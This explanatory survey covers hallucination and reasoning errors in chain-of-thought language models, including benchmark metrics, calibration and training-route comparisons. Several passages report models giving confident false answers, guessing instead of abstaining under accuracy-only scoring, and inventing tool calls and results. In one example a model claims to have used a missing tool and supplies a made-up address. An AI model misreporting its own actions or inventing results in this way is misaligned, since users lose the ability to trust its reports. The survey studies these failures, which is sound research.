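# Hallucination and reasoning errors in chain-of-thought language models

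## What chain-of-thought reasoning and hallucination are, and how both are measured

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Hallucination usually means output that reads as fact but is false, or that is not supported by the source the model was working from.

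Hallucinations can occur within a chain of thought because the intermediate steps are generated text like any other. A step can contain a wrong date, misstate the question or draw a conclusion that does not follow, and later steps may build on the error. This problem became more pressing after OpenAI released o1 in 2024 and other developers followed with models that write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. Longer reasoning has brought large gains in mathematics and programming, but it also creates more opportunities for error and makes it harder to judge how far to trust the confidence attached to an answer.

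### Writing one token at a time

A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given everything written so far, it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. The probability of a whole response y to a question x is therefore a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

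Every factor after the first depends on what the model has already written. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a stock example in which a juggler has 16 balls, half of them are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. The model writes that 16 / 2 = 8 balls are golf balls. That 8 becomes part of the input for the next line, 8 / 2 = 4. If the first line had given 6, the natural continuation would have been 6 / 2 = 3. A later line can retract an earlier one ("wait, that is wrong"), but the earlier line is never deleted. The full text of one such run, from question to final answer, is called a reasoning trace.

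In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucination originates in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns the distribution of language from a huge corpus. They don't blame token-by-token writing, because any probability distribution over whole texts can be written as the product above. Statistically, writing this way matters no more than the fact that people speak one word at a time. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays are arbitrary. Their analysis gives a lower bound on errors for such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays, even if the corpus contains no errors. When they asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different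 wrong dates in three attempts.

### Prompting for steps and training for them

The older way to get a chain of thought is to prompt for it, either by putting a few worked examples, steps included, before the question or by adding "Let's think step by step". Neither prompt changes the model. A reasoning model writes out long working by default because of extra training. Wang and colleagues point out that the two kinds of model have essentially the same structure, so the difference lies in the training. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) compares the text of an ordinary model, which follows one approach and stops, with that of a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, which tries several approaches and keeps re-checking them.

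Developers have built reasoning models in three ways, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used all three in the work it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

The most radical approach uses reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek gave a pretrained model problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and rewarded only a correct final answer and the right format, with the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. The model wrote 16 responses to each question. The training algorithm scored each response by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The average is 0.25, so each right response scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then raises the probability of the text in the right responses and lowers it in the wrong ones. The resulting model,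 R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning, so a trace that reaches the right answer through a false statement gets the same reward as one with no false statements. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) suggests this lack of constraint as a possible cause of hallucination.

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example texts, using a small set of readable worked traces that numbered in the thousands. After a round of reinforcement learning, the intermediate model helped to produce about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added 200,000 examples of other kinds. DeepSeek then returned to the pretrained model, fine-tuned it on all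 800,000 examples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that SFT followed by reinforcement learning has become the dominant recipe.

Distillation alone is a cheaper way to train a reasoning model. The developer only fine-tunes a smaller model on traces that a stronger one wrote. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) reports that DeepSeek did this with existing Qwen and Llama models, using the same 800,000 examples. A distilled model learns to imitate good traces, but its training never rewards it for getting its own answers right.

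Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, sort reasoning models by these three routes. This matters because studies disagree on whether reasoning models hallucinate more than ordinary ones. Some models don't fit neatly into one group. Other developers have applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's distilled models, which moves them into the SFT-then-reinforcement group. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) classifies Qwen3-8B as distilled, but that model learned partly from its teacher's traces and partly from the teacher's corrections to its own traces. The training methods for most commercial models are not public, so comparisons between routes rely largely on models with published training details.

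### False statements and invalid steps

Researchers disagree about what counts as a "hallucination." Kalai and colleagues use the word for plausible falsehoods. Following earlier work, they separate falsehoods that contradict the prompt from those that contradict the training data or the outside world. In their example of the first kind, DeepSeek-V3 was given the word "DEEPSEEK" and miscounted its Ds, answering "2" or "3" in ten trials. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, find that the most common definition also includes nonsensical text, and therefore bad logic, while some researchers restrict the term to statements that the source does not support.

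Distinguishing hallucinations from reasoning errors helps when following an error through a trace. A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false or unsupported by the given source. A reasoning error is a step that does not follow from what precedes it, whether or not its content is true. Lee and Hockenmaier draw nearly the same distinction between what they call groundedness and validity. For example, the step "Einstein died in 1965" is ungrounded if the question gave the year as 1955, and invalid if earlier steps had established that he was born in 1879 and died at 76.

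Either fault can occur without the other. Here is an invented trace for the question "Did the Eiffel Tower open before Marie Curie won her first Nobel Prize?"

1. The Eiffel Tower opened in 1887.
2. Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867, so she won her first Nobel Prize in 1903.
3. 1887 is earlier than 1903, so the tower opened first.

Step 1 is a hallucination because the tower opened in 1889, but it is not a reasoning error because it draws no inference. Step 2 is a reasoning error but not a hallucination. Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won the prize in 1903, but the year of the prize does not follow from her year of birth. Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. The final answer, yes, is correct.

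A grader who looked only at that answer would give the trace full marks. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a benchmark of annotated solutions in which 51.8% of the correct-answer traces on olympiad-level problems contained an invalid step. Catching such cases requires marking the steps, a job researchers increasingly give to a second language model. The rubric in *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), for example, has a judge model read each step and score the trace from 1 to 5 on factuality, with a separate score for coherence. The separation is imperfect because the factuality score also drops for "unsupported assumptions", which a stricter reader might count as faults of reasoning.

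### Accuracy, hallucination rate and abstention

Most published hallucination figures come from grading only the final answers to short factual questions, not the reasoning trace. Even for these questions, the figure depends on whether a model that lacks the answer guesses or abstains, either by declining to answer or by responding that it does not know.

Suppose two models get the same 100 questions and both answer the same 40 correctly. One guesses on the other 60 and gets them all wrong, while the second abstains. Both are 40% accurate, but only the first has produced false statements.

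Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built the *AA-Omniscience* benchmark around this difference, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. They instruct the model to answer only if it is confident. A grading model marks each response correct, partially correct (such as 25 when the reference answer is 24.8), incorrect or not attempted. They define the hallucination rate as the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of responses that were incorrect, partially correct or not attempted. A second measure, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

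The table applies both formulas to the invented pair and to two OpenAI models. The counts for the OpenAI models come from *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues. They are results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* had already distinguished "not attempted" from "incorrect" for these questions.

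| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, guesses | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% | −20 |
| Invented, abstains | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0% | 40 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% | −4 |

o4-mini's accuracy is two points higher, but it also gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI uses "rate of hallucination" for the share of *all* questions answered wrongly, which is 75% for o4-mini, while the formula of Jackson and colleagues gives 99% for the same answers. Figures from different sources are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

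Most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guesses are sometimes right, so a model that always guesses will usually outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is a large part of why hallucination persists, because developers who tune their models to such benchmarks are rewarding guesses.

The hallucination rate is also flawed, because a model can reach 0% by never answering. Such a model would score 0 on the index, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. Two models tied for the highest accuracy in their tests, at 39%. xAI's Grok 4 had a hallucination rate of 64% and OpenAI's GPT-5 had one of 81%, which works out to roughly 39 and 49 wrong answers per hundred questions.

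Scores have risen a great deal since. On the revised version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in late 2026 with 79% accuracy and an index of 67. The gap between those figures implies about 12 wrong answers per hundred questions, more than half of the 21 it did not get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is close behind at 8%, so a low rate does not require wide knowledge.

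### Calibration and ranking

Abstaining well requires a confidence score, which indicates how likely an answer is to be right. The score can come from token probabilities, from the share of repeated runs that reach the same answer, or from a number the model writes when asked how confident it is. A confidence score can be good in two ways.

One is calibration: of the answers given at 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. In symbols, with n_b of the N answers in bin b,

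ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Zero is perfect.

Confidence scores can also be judged on discrimination, which is how well they rank right answers above wrong ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 means that the ranking is no better than chance. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies that a tied pair counts as half a correct ranking.

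Two small examples show how far apart the measures can be.

(a) A model gives ten answers, all at 90% confidence, and six are right. All ten fall in one bin, with confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.60, so ECE is 0.30. Each of the 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5.

A model gives six right answers at 60% confidence and four wrong ones at 50%. The gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.40 in the 60% bin, where accuracy is 1.0, and 0.50 in the 50% bin, where accuracy is 0. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.44. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is 1.0 because every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

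The model in (a) has the better ECE, although its confidence does not help identify the four errors. In (b), discarding every answer below 55% would remove exactly the wrong ones. If every 90% in (a) is relabelled as 60%, ECE falls to zero, but AUROC stays at 0.5 because right and wrong answers still have the same confidence. Relabelling the two levels in (b) as 100% and 0% makes both measures perfect. Rescaling can therefore correct the confidence values when the ranking is good, but it cannot rank answers that all have the same confidence.

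The ECE of 0.44 in (b) also depends on how the answers are binned, which papers do not always make prominent. With all ten answers in one bin, average confidence is 56% and accuracy is 60%, so ECE is only 0.04. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* uses a smoothed version of ECE that avoids fixed bins. It also reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which reflects both calibration and ranking. Lower is better, so (b) does better than (a) on the Brier score, at about 0.20 against 0.33, although (a) has the better ECE.

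AUROC has the opposite limitation. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model which inflates all its confidences by the same amount keeps the same AUROC, so a high value does not show that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC despite this limitation, because models' stated confidences are often on the wrong scale and agreement among a handful of runs can take only a few values.

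How much ranking matters depends on how a user plans to use the score. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) collects published AUROC values for realistic factual questions and finds that they cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. It then simulates a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. Withholding enough low-confidence answers to cut the error rate to 5% also discards 52% of the valid answers. The share of valid answers lost drops below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, which no method the paper reviews had reached on knowledge-heavy questions.

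All of these measures need an answer that a grader can mark right or wrong. Short factual questions and competition problems mostly have such answers, but Yao and colleagues still had to replace exact matching with a judge model, because "Abode of Peace" and "Brunei" name the same country. Confidence and correctness are both hard to define for an essay or a medical summary, because many different texts would be acceptable.

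## Whether reasoning raises or lowers the rate of hallucination

In April 2025 OpenAI published a system card, a report on safety and performance, for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. It includes results from PersonQA, a test that asks for facts about public figures. o3 gave false answers to 33% of the questions and o4-mini to 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1. o3 also answered more questions correctly than o1, 59% compared with 47%. Both of o3's rates were higher than o1's because it attempted many more questions.

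A few months earlier, DeepSeek had reported that R1 scored higher on SimpleQA after its reasoning training. Yao and colleagues started their study from the apparent conflict between the two companies' results. The results may not conflict, since a model's accuracy and its number of false answers can both go up, as o3's did.

Neither result isolates the effect of reasoning, because o3 and o1 may differ in many ways besides how they reason. A better test changes only the reasoning. Researchers have tried this by changing the prompt, the amount of thinking a model may do before it answers, or the model's training. Their results conflict, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each study counted as a hallucination.

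### Asking a model for steps

The clearest evidence that step-by-step prompting reduces hallucination comes from medicine. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) ran 11 models on seven tasks. Three test reasoning: judging whether a randomly suggested answer to an exam question is right, answering questions whose listed options are all wrong, and responding to nonsense questions. The other four test memory for the medical literature, for instance by asking for the title of the article with a given PubMed number. To get step-by-step reasoning, the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to each question.

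Step-by-step reasoning reduced hallucination in 86.4% of comparisons. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to more than 97%, which removed over three quarters of its errors. However, physicians who checked models' responses to real case reports still found hallucinations.

The 86.4% is the share of comparisons in which hallucination fell, and doesn't measure how far it fell. The prompt's role also differs between models. The first version of the study included o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning even without the added sentence. Kim and colleagues describe the gains of such recent models as moderate but consistent.

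The scoring matters too. In that first version, a correct answer earned 1 point and an incorrect one lost 0.25. For a model with accuracy a, the average score is

S = a − 0.25 × (1 − a) = 1.25a − 0.25

which is accuracy on a different scale. The formula has no separate value for "I don't know", so a model that admits ignorance does no better than one that invents an answer. A higher score shows that the model got more questions right. It cannot show whether the model became more or less willing to make something up when it lacked the answer.

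Other medical results are less favourable. *Med-HEAL* (2026) tested models on questions about hospital discharge summaries. Chain-of-thought prompting modestly improved the accuracy of models that already reasoned well, while others gained nothing or became slightly less accurate. High starting accuracy can't fully explain these results. Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 had little left to gain because they answered more than 89% of the questions correctly without the prompt, but the weakest model, BioMistral, started at 53.8% and had room to improve.

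*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) reports that, among 15 models, those with explicit reasoning hallucinated more often than the rest (on 68.7% of prompts against 64.7%). The reasoning models also made more logic errors, which the study attributes to false premises carried forward from early in the trace. However, they failed to follow instructions less often (7.6% against 10.5%) and made fewer unsafe recommendations (12.2% against 14%).

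The rates are so high because of how the researchers chose the prompts. According to the later version of *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had hallucinated every time on all 131 of them. With 131 prompts, four percentage points is about five prompts per model. The two groups also contain different models from different developers. The first includes o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Kim and colleagues changed the prompt and kept the model the same, so their study is the better test of prompting. The red-teaming result is still a reason to doubt that the benefit extends to questions chosen because they mislead models.

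### Giving a model more time to think

Many reasoning models have a setting that limits how much they think before answering, and some let the user turn thinking off. This allows a clean experiment, because the amount of thinking can change while the model's weights stay the same.

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests models in small worlds whose true state a program tracks at every moment. It defines a hallucination as any claim that is false in that world. This broad definition covers both misreading the colour of a door and reading everything correctly but miscalculating where a flood will be in two moves.

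The first set of worlds consists of gridworlds, which are game maps with rooms, doors, rivers and fires, given to the model as text. The second consists of chess positions. The third consists of records, up to 60,000 characters long, of an AI agent's command-line session on software tasks. The table shows the share of wrong answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with thinking off and with thinking set to medium.

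| Questions | GPT-5.5, off | GPT-5.5, medium | Sonnet 4.6, off | Sonnet 4.6, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworlds, all | 4.8% | 5.0% | 7.2% | 7.7% |
| Gridworlds, cause and effect | 24.5% | 25.3% | 19.7% | 24.0% |
| Chess | 48.3% | 0.3% | 39.7% | 19.8% |
| Command-line sessions | 13.6% | 5.9% | 20.8% | 17.8% |

In the gridworlds, thinking made almost no difference to GPT-5.5, whose error rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% at every setting. Sonnet 4.6 got slightly worse, mainly on cause-and-effect questions, such as which tiles an agent will still be able to cross after the water has advanced for several steps. Its error rate on these questions was 19.7% with thinking off, 25.0% at the low setting and 27.1% at the maximum. Most of the increase came between off and low, and the rise after that was uneven. Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar increase, from 20.1% to 25.2%.

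Liu and colleagues hypothesize that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate states when it should be relying on what it observed. A related result loosely fits this hypothesis. On one puzzle, Opus 4.6 with thinking off made more errors when a notice board in the room correctly stated the rules (42.0%) than when there was no board (28.4%), so extra text can increase errors even when it is true. However, thinking helped Sonnet slightly on the twelve hardest combinations of level and text format, reducing its average error rate from 20.0% to 17.9%. Several of those levels are cause-and-effect puzzles.

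In chess, by contrast, thinking cut GPT-5.5's errors from almost half the questions to almost none. One type of question lists 25 to 88 moves without showing a board and asks how many pieces one side has lost. GPT-5.5 got 85.4% of these wrong with thinking off and none wrong with it on. Counting captures over dozens of moves takes working space, and the default limits were 256 tokens for an answer and 16,000 for thinking. The chess figures therefore compare long reasoning with hardly any. Liu and colleagues make the same point about the command-line test, treating the gap between thinking and standard models as an upper bound on the real difference.

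In the command-line sessions, Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose with each increase in thinking, from 79.2% with thinking off to 86.2% at the maximum setting. GPT-5.5 gained most from the first increase and reached its highest accuracy, 96.6%, at the high setting.

About a fifth of these questions have "cannot determine" as the right answer. GPT-5.5 got 80.8% of them right with thinking off, then 77.9%, 76.9%, 84.3% and 78.6% as the thinking budget rose. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly interferes with abstention, but the dip at the low and medium settings amounts to three or four answers out of around a hundred, and Sonnet 4.6 did better on these questions at every thinking setting than with thinking off. Extra thinking nearly eliminated GPT-5.5's other errors in these sessions, but the model still got roughly one in five of the unanswerable questions wrong.

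*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests abstention on a much larger scale, with 62,411 things that do not exist. Jung and Gonen recombined pieces of real names to make terms such as "entermolecule chemistry" and events such as the "Battle for Wagner", then discarded any name that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A judge model classifies each response as abstaining or not, and every response that does not abstain counts as a hallucination.

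The wording of the question has a large effect on the hallucination rate. OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, on its low reasoning setting, wrongly treated an invented term as real 4% of the time when asked whether it existed. When the question assumed the same kind of term existed and asked where it came from, the model supplied an answer 73% of the time.

More reasoning reduced the problem. At the medium setting, the 73% fell to 44%, and the rate fell for all eight combinations of question type and kind of name that Jung and Gonen tested. However, the model's traces often grew so long at the medium and high settings that they hit the token limit, and the published rates cover only runs that produced a final answer. If the unfinished runs were the ones in which the model was inventing something, the true improvement is smaller.

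Jung and Gonen also report that reasoning models hallucinated more than ordinary ones. This comparison is weaker than the one between settings because it compares GPT-OSS-20B and a distilled DeepSeek model with unrelated models such as Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma 3 12B, an ordinary model, had the highest hallucination rate on most question types, including 87% when asked what an invented term means. Some of the models with the lowest rates also tended to refuse questions about real things, so those rates may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse.

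Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstaining responses by hand and found that 17% still contained false claims, which the benchmark's rate does not count. For example, a model asked about an invented train crash would answer that it knew of no such event, then describe a different event that had not happened either.

### Comparing models by how their developers trained them

Unlike prompts and thinking budgets, training permanently changes the model. The o3 figures raised the suspicion that training for reasoning makes models worse at recognising gaps in their knowledge.

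Yao and colleagues compared 12 reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, grouping the pairs by training route. Each model answered the SimpleQA questions and 17,944 questions from TriviaQA, an easier trivia set, without access to documents. The table shows the ordinary model's accuracy, then the reasoning model's.

| Reasoning model | Ordinary counterpart | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
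| **Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning** | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | same model, thinking off | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| GLM-4-Z1-9B | GLM-4-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | GLM-4-32B-Base | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| **Reinforcement learning alone** | | | |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | MiMo-7B-Base | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| DeepMath-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
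| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| **Distillation alone** | | | |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B-Base | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

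All eight results in the first group improved. In the second group, five of six got worse, some of them drastically. Two of the five distilled models improved on TriviaQA, but all five got worse when averaged over both tests. For Qwen3-14B, that average fell by 0.4 points.

Yao and colleagues conclude that the full two-stage process reduces hallucination, while either stage alone increases it. The pattern is suggestive, but the study has several problems, some of them serious.

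Not all the pairs compare a model before and after training. Qwen3-32B is the same trained model with thinking switched on or off, so that row belongs with the experiments on thinking time. DeepSeek never released its base model through a service the researchers could use, and the base model behind GLM-4-Z1-9B is not public, so for both they substituted an ordinary model that had received its own further training. Only GLM-4-Z1-32B is compared with a base model, as in nearly all the rows of the other two groups. Differences in size also complicate the comparison between groups, since DeepSeek-R1 is enormous and two of the three models in the second group have 7 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed released models rather than training their own, and that a proper test would control the data and the training settings.

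The study also scores only accuracy, so it does not separate false answers from abstentions or from runs that never reach an answer. In one of its examples, DeepMath-Zero was asked for a line of dialogue from a television series, repeated an invented quotation over and over, and never produced a final answer. This is a failure, and the trace contains a hallucination, but the user would have received no false answer. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero's drop in accuracy from 45.4% to 15.5% could include many such cases. Accuracy and false answers can also rise together, as the o3 figures show, so o3 would count as an improvement on o1 if only accuracy were scored.

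### Two behaviours, and a table that cannot be right

Yao and colleagues went on to ask what goes wrong in the traces. They describe two behaviours. In *flaw repetition*, the model keeps returning to the same mistaken idea in slightly different words. In *think-answer mismatch*, the final answer differs from the conclusion of the reasoning. Their example of a mismatch is a trace that settles on Freddie Keppard as the founder of the Red Hot Peppers, a jazz band, followed by an answer that names Fred Hager. (The study marks Keppard as correct, although the band was Jelly Roll Morton's, so its answer key has an error of its own here.)

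A judge model looked for both behaviours in the wrong answers of one model per training route. The figures are percentages of those wrong answers.

| Route | Flaw repetition, SimpleQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA | Flaw repetition, TriviaQA | Mismatch, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 5.6 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 17.8 | 4.6 | 14.7 | 4.3 |
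| Distillation alone | 9.7 | 1.0 | 17.9 | 1.7 |

Both behaviours were more common after reinforcement learning alone, and repetition was more common after distillation. But the numbers are too small to support Yao and colleagues' claim that these behaviours are important causes of hallucination. Even if no answer showed both, together they would account for at most about 22% of the wrong answers in any group, so most wrong answers have some other explanation. For the model that went through both training stages, they account for fewer than 7%.

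The researchers also measured calibration by asking each TriviaQA question ten times and using the share of runs that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. Expected calibration error fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B. It rose by 0.042 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero, by 0.073 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B, and by 0.015 to 0.127 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The direction of change matches the accuracy results, but the final levels differ less clearly. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, whose calibration worsened, ended up within 0.01 of GLM-4-Z1-32B, whose calibration improved. Only one pair of models represents the two-stage route, so it is hard to know whether the route or the model is responsible.

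Finally, Yao and colleagues claim that models trained by only one of the two methods lose information about their own uncertainty from their internal states. To test this, they trained a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations at the end of the question to predict whether the model will answer correctly. They report that the probe's accuracy fell from 54.5% to 34.4% for DeepMath-Zero and from 53.9% to 15.5% for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, but rose for the two-stage models.

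These numbers cannot be probe accuracies, as the study takes them to be. Nine of the ten match the same models' TriviaQA accuracy to the decimal. The exception is the MiMo base model, with 53.9 in one place and 45.4 in the other. The values are also implausible. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero answers 15.5% of TriviaQA questions correctly, so a probe that always predicted "wrong" would be right about 84.5% of the time, far more often than the 15.5% reported for the trained probe. Most likely somebody copied the wrong column. Whatever the cause, the table does not support the claim that these models lose track of their uncertainty internally, though the claim might still be true.

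In a smaller analysis that is sound, Yao and colleagues measured how far the parameters of four reasoning models had moved from those of their base models. GLM-4-Z1-32B's moved furthest, and its accuracy went up. This is evidence against the idea, which some researchers suspect is true, that training for reasoning overwrites factual knowledge. If it did, the models whose parameters changed most should hallucinate most.

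### Training the same model with and without reasoning

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained models themselves, as Yao and colleagues had called for, and studied a different kind of hallucination, which involves tools. Developers often connect a language model to tools, which are outside programs such as a search engine or a booking system. The model calls a tool by writing its name and the details of the request. It can hallucinate by calling a tool that does not exist or by making up a tool's result.

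The benchmark contains requests built around 296 tools, none of which the model has. In the first test, the model has no tools. One request asks it to use a tool called "get_restaurant_address" to find the Blue Elephant Restaurant. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model, responded as if it had used the tool and gave the address as 123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA. In the second test, the model has one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both tests, the correct response is to say that the necessary tool is missing.

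The key experiment uses reinforcement learning to train two versions of that same Qwen model on a tool-use task. One version calls tools directly, while the other has to write out its reasoning first. The training data, reward and settings are the same for both.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hallucination, no tools | Hallucination, irrelevant tool | Reward on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
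| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Training without reasoning made the problem slightly worse, while training with reasoning made it almost universal. The model had not simply become bad at following instructions, since its score on IFEval, which tests that skill, fell only slightly, from 62.4 to 59.8. Its score on a separate test of tool use rose from 13.6 to 23.5.

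This is the best evidence that training for reasoning can cause hallucination. The wording of the claim has become stronger over time. The full text of *The Reasoning Trap* mostly says that the two are associated, while the abstract that Yin and colleagues published at the ACL conference in 2026 describes the relationship as causal. The causal claim seems defensible for this model and this task, except that the two versions of the model learned different amounts from the same training. The version with reasoning ended with a much higher reward, so it had also learned the rewarded behaviour, calling tools, much more thoroughly. Every training problem came with the tools needed to solve it, and the reward depended on the outcome, so the model never had a reason to learn to say that a tool was missing. A version without reasoning that reached the same reward might have invented more tools too.

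Yin and colleagues tried to rule out overfitting to tool use by training the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that involve no tools. The rate of tool hallucination rose in both tests as the model got better at mathematics. They show the increase only in a graph, without figures, and did no matching run without reasoning. So something about this training transfers to tool use, but the mathematics experiment alone does not show that reasoning causes the transfer.

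They also compared existing models, much as Yao and colleagues did. In every pair, the reasoning version invented more tools, although some differences were small. With no tools available, Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4% when thinking was switched on, or about four more of the 296 requests. The rate for the much larger Kimi-K2 rose from 1.0% to 4.4%, and the rate for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters rose from 3.4% to 29.4%. All of these were far below the specially trained model's 90%. Commercial-scale training presumably does a good deal to discourage inventing tools.

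The paper's account of the mechanism is less settled than its main result. Yin and colleagues compared the model's internal activations before and after the mathematics training. Activations for mathematics problems hardly changed, with a similarity above 0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical, but for tool requests the similarity fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers. They infer that the training disrupts how the model represents tools. But when they repeated the comparison after the tool training, similarity in the early layers was around 0.86 to 0.88 for both tool requests and mathematics problems. The disruption is therefore not always specific to tools, even though the tool training produced the worst hallucination.

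Attempts to bring the hallucination rate back down had limited success. Instructing the model not to use tools it had not been given lowered the rate from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and dishonest responses lowered it to 55.8%, but the reward on the tool-use task fell from 0.45 to 0.34. Both rates are still well above the original model's 34.8%.

### Knowing more and abstaining less

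Two model pairs appear in both *The Reasoning Trap* and the study by Yao and colleagues. In each pair, the version that reasons answers more factual questions correctly but also invents tools more often. DeepSeek-R1 scores 28.5% on SimpleQA, against 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3, but its rate of inventing tools when it has none is 17.6%, against 10.8%. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B gains four points on TriviaQA, and its rate of invented tools rises from 5.1% to 8.8%.

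These results are compatible because the benchmarks require different behaviour. SimpleQA and TriviaQA contain questions that have answers, and a model that thinks for longer is more likely to find them. The tool benchmark contains only requests that the model cannot fulfil, so a model can do well only by declining. Persisting towards an answer could therefore help on the question sets and hurt on the tool benchmark. In the no-tools test, the user also names the missing tool as if it existed, which resembles the questions that misled most models in PhantomBench.

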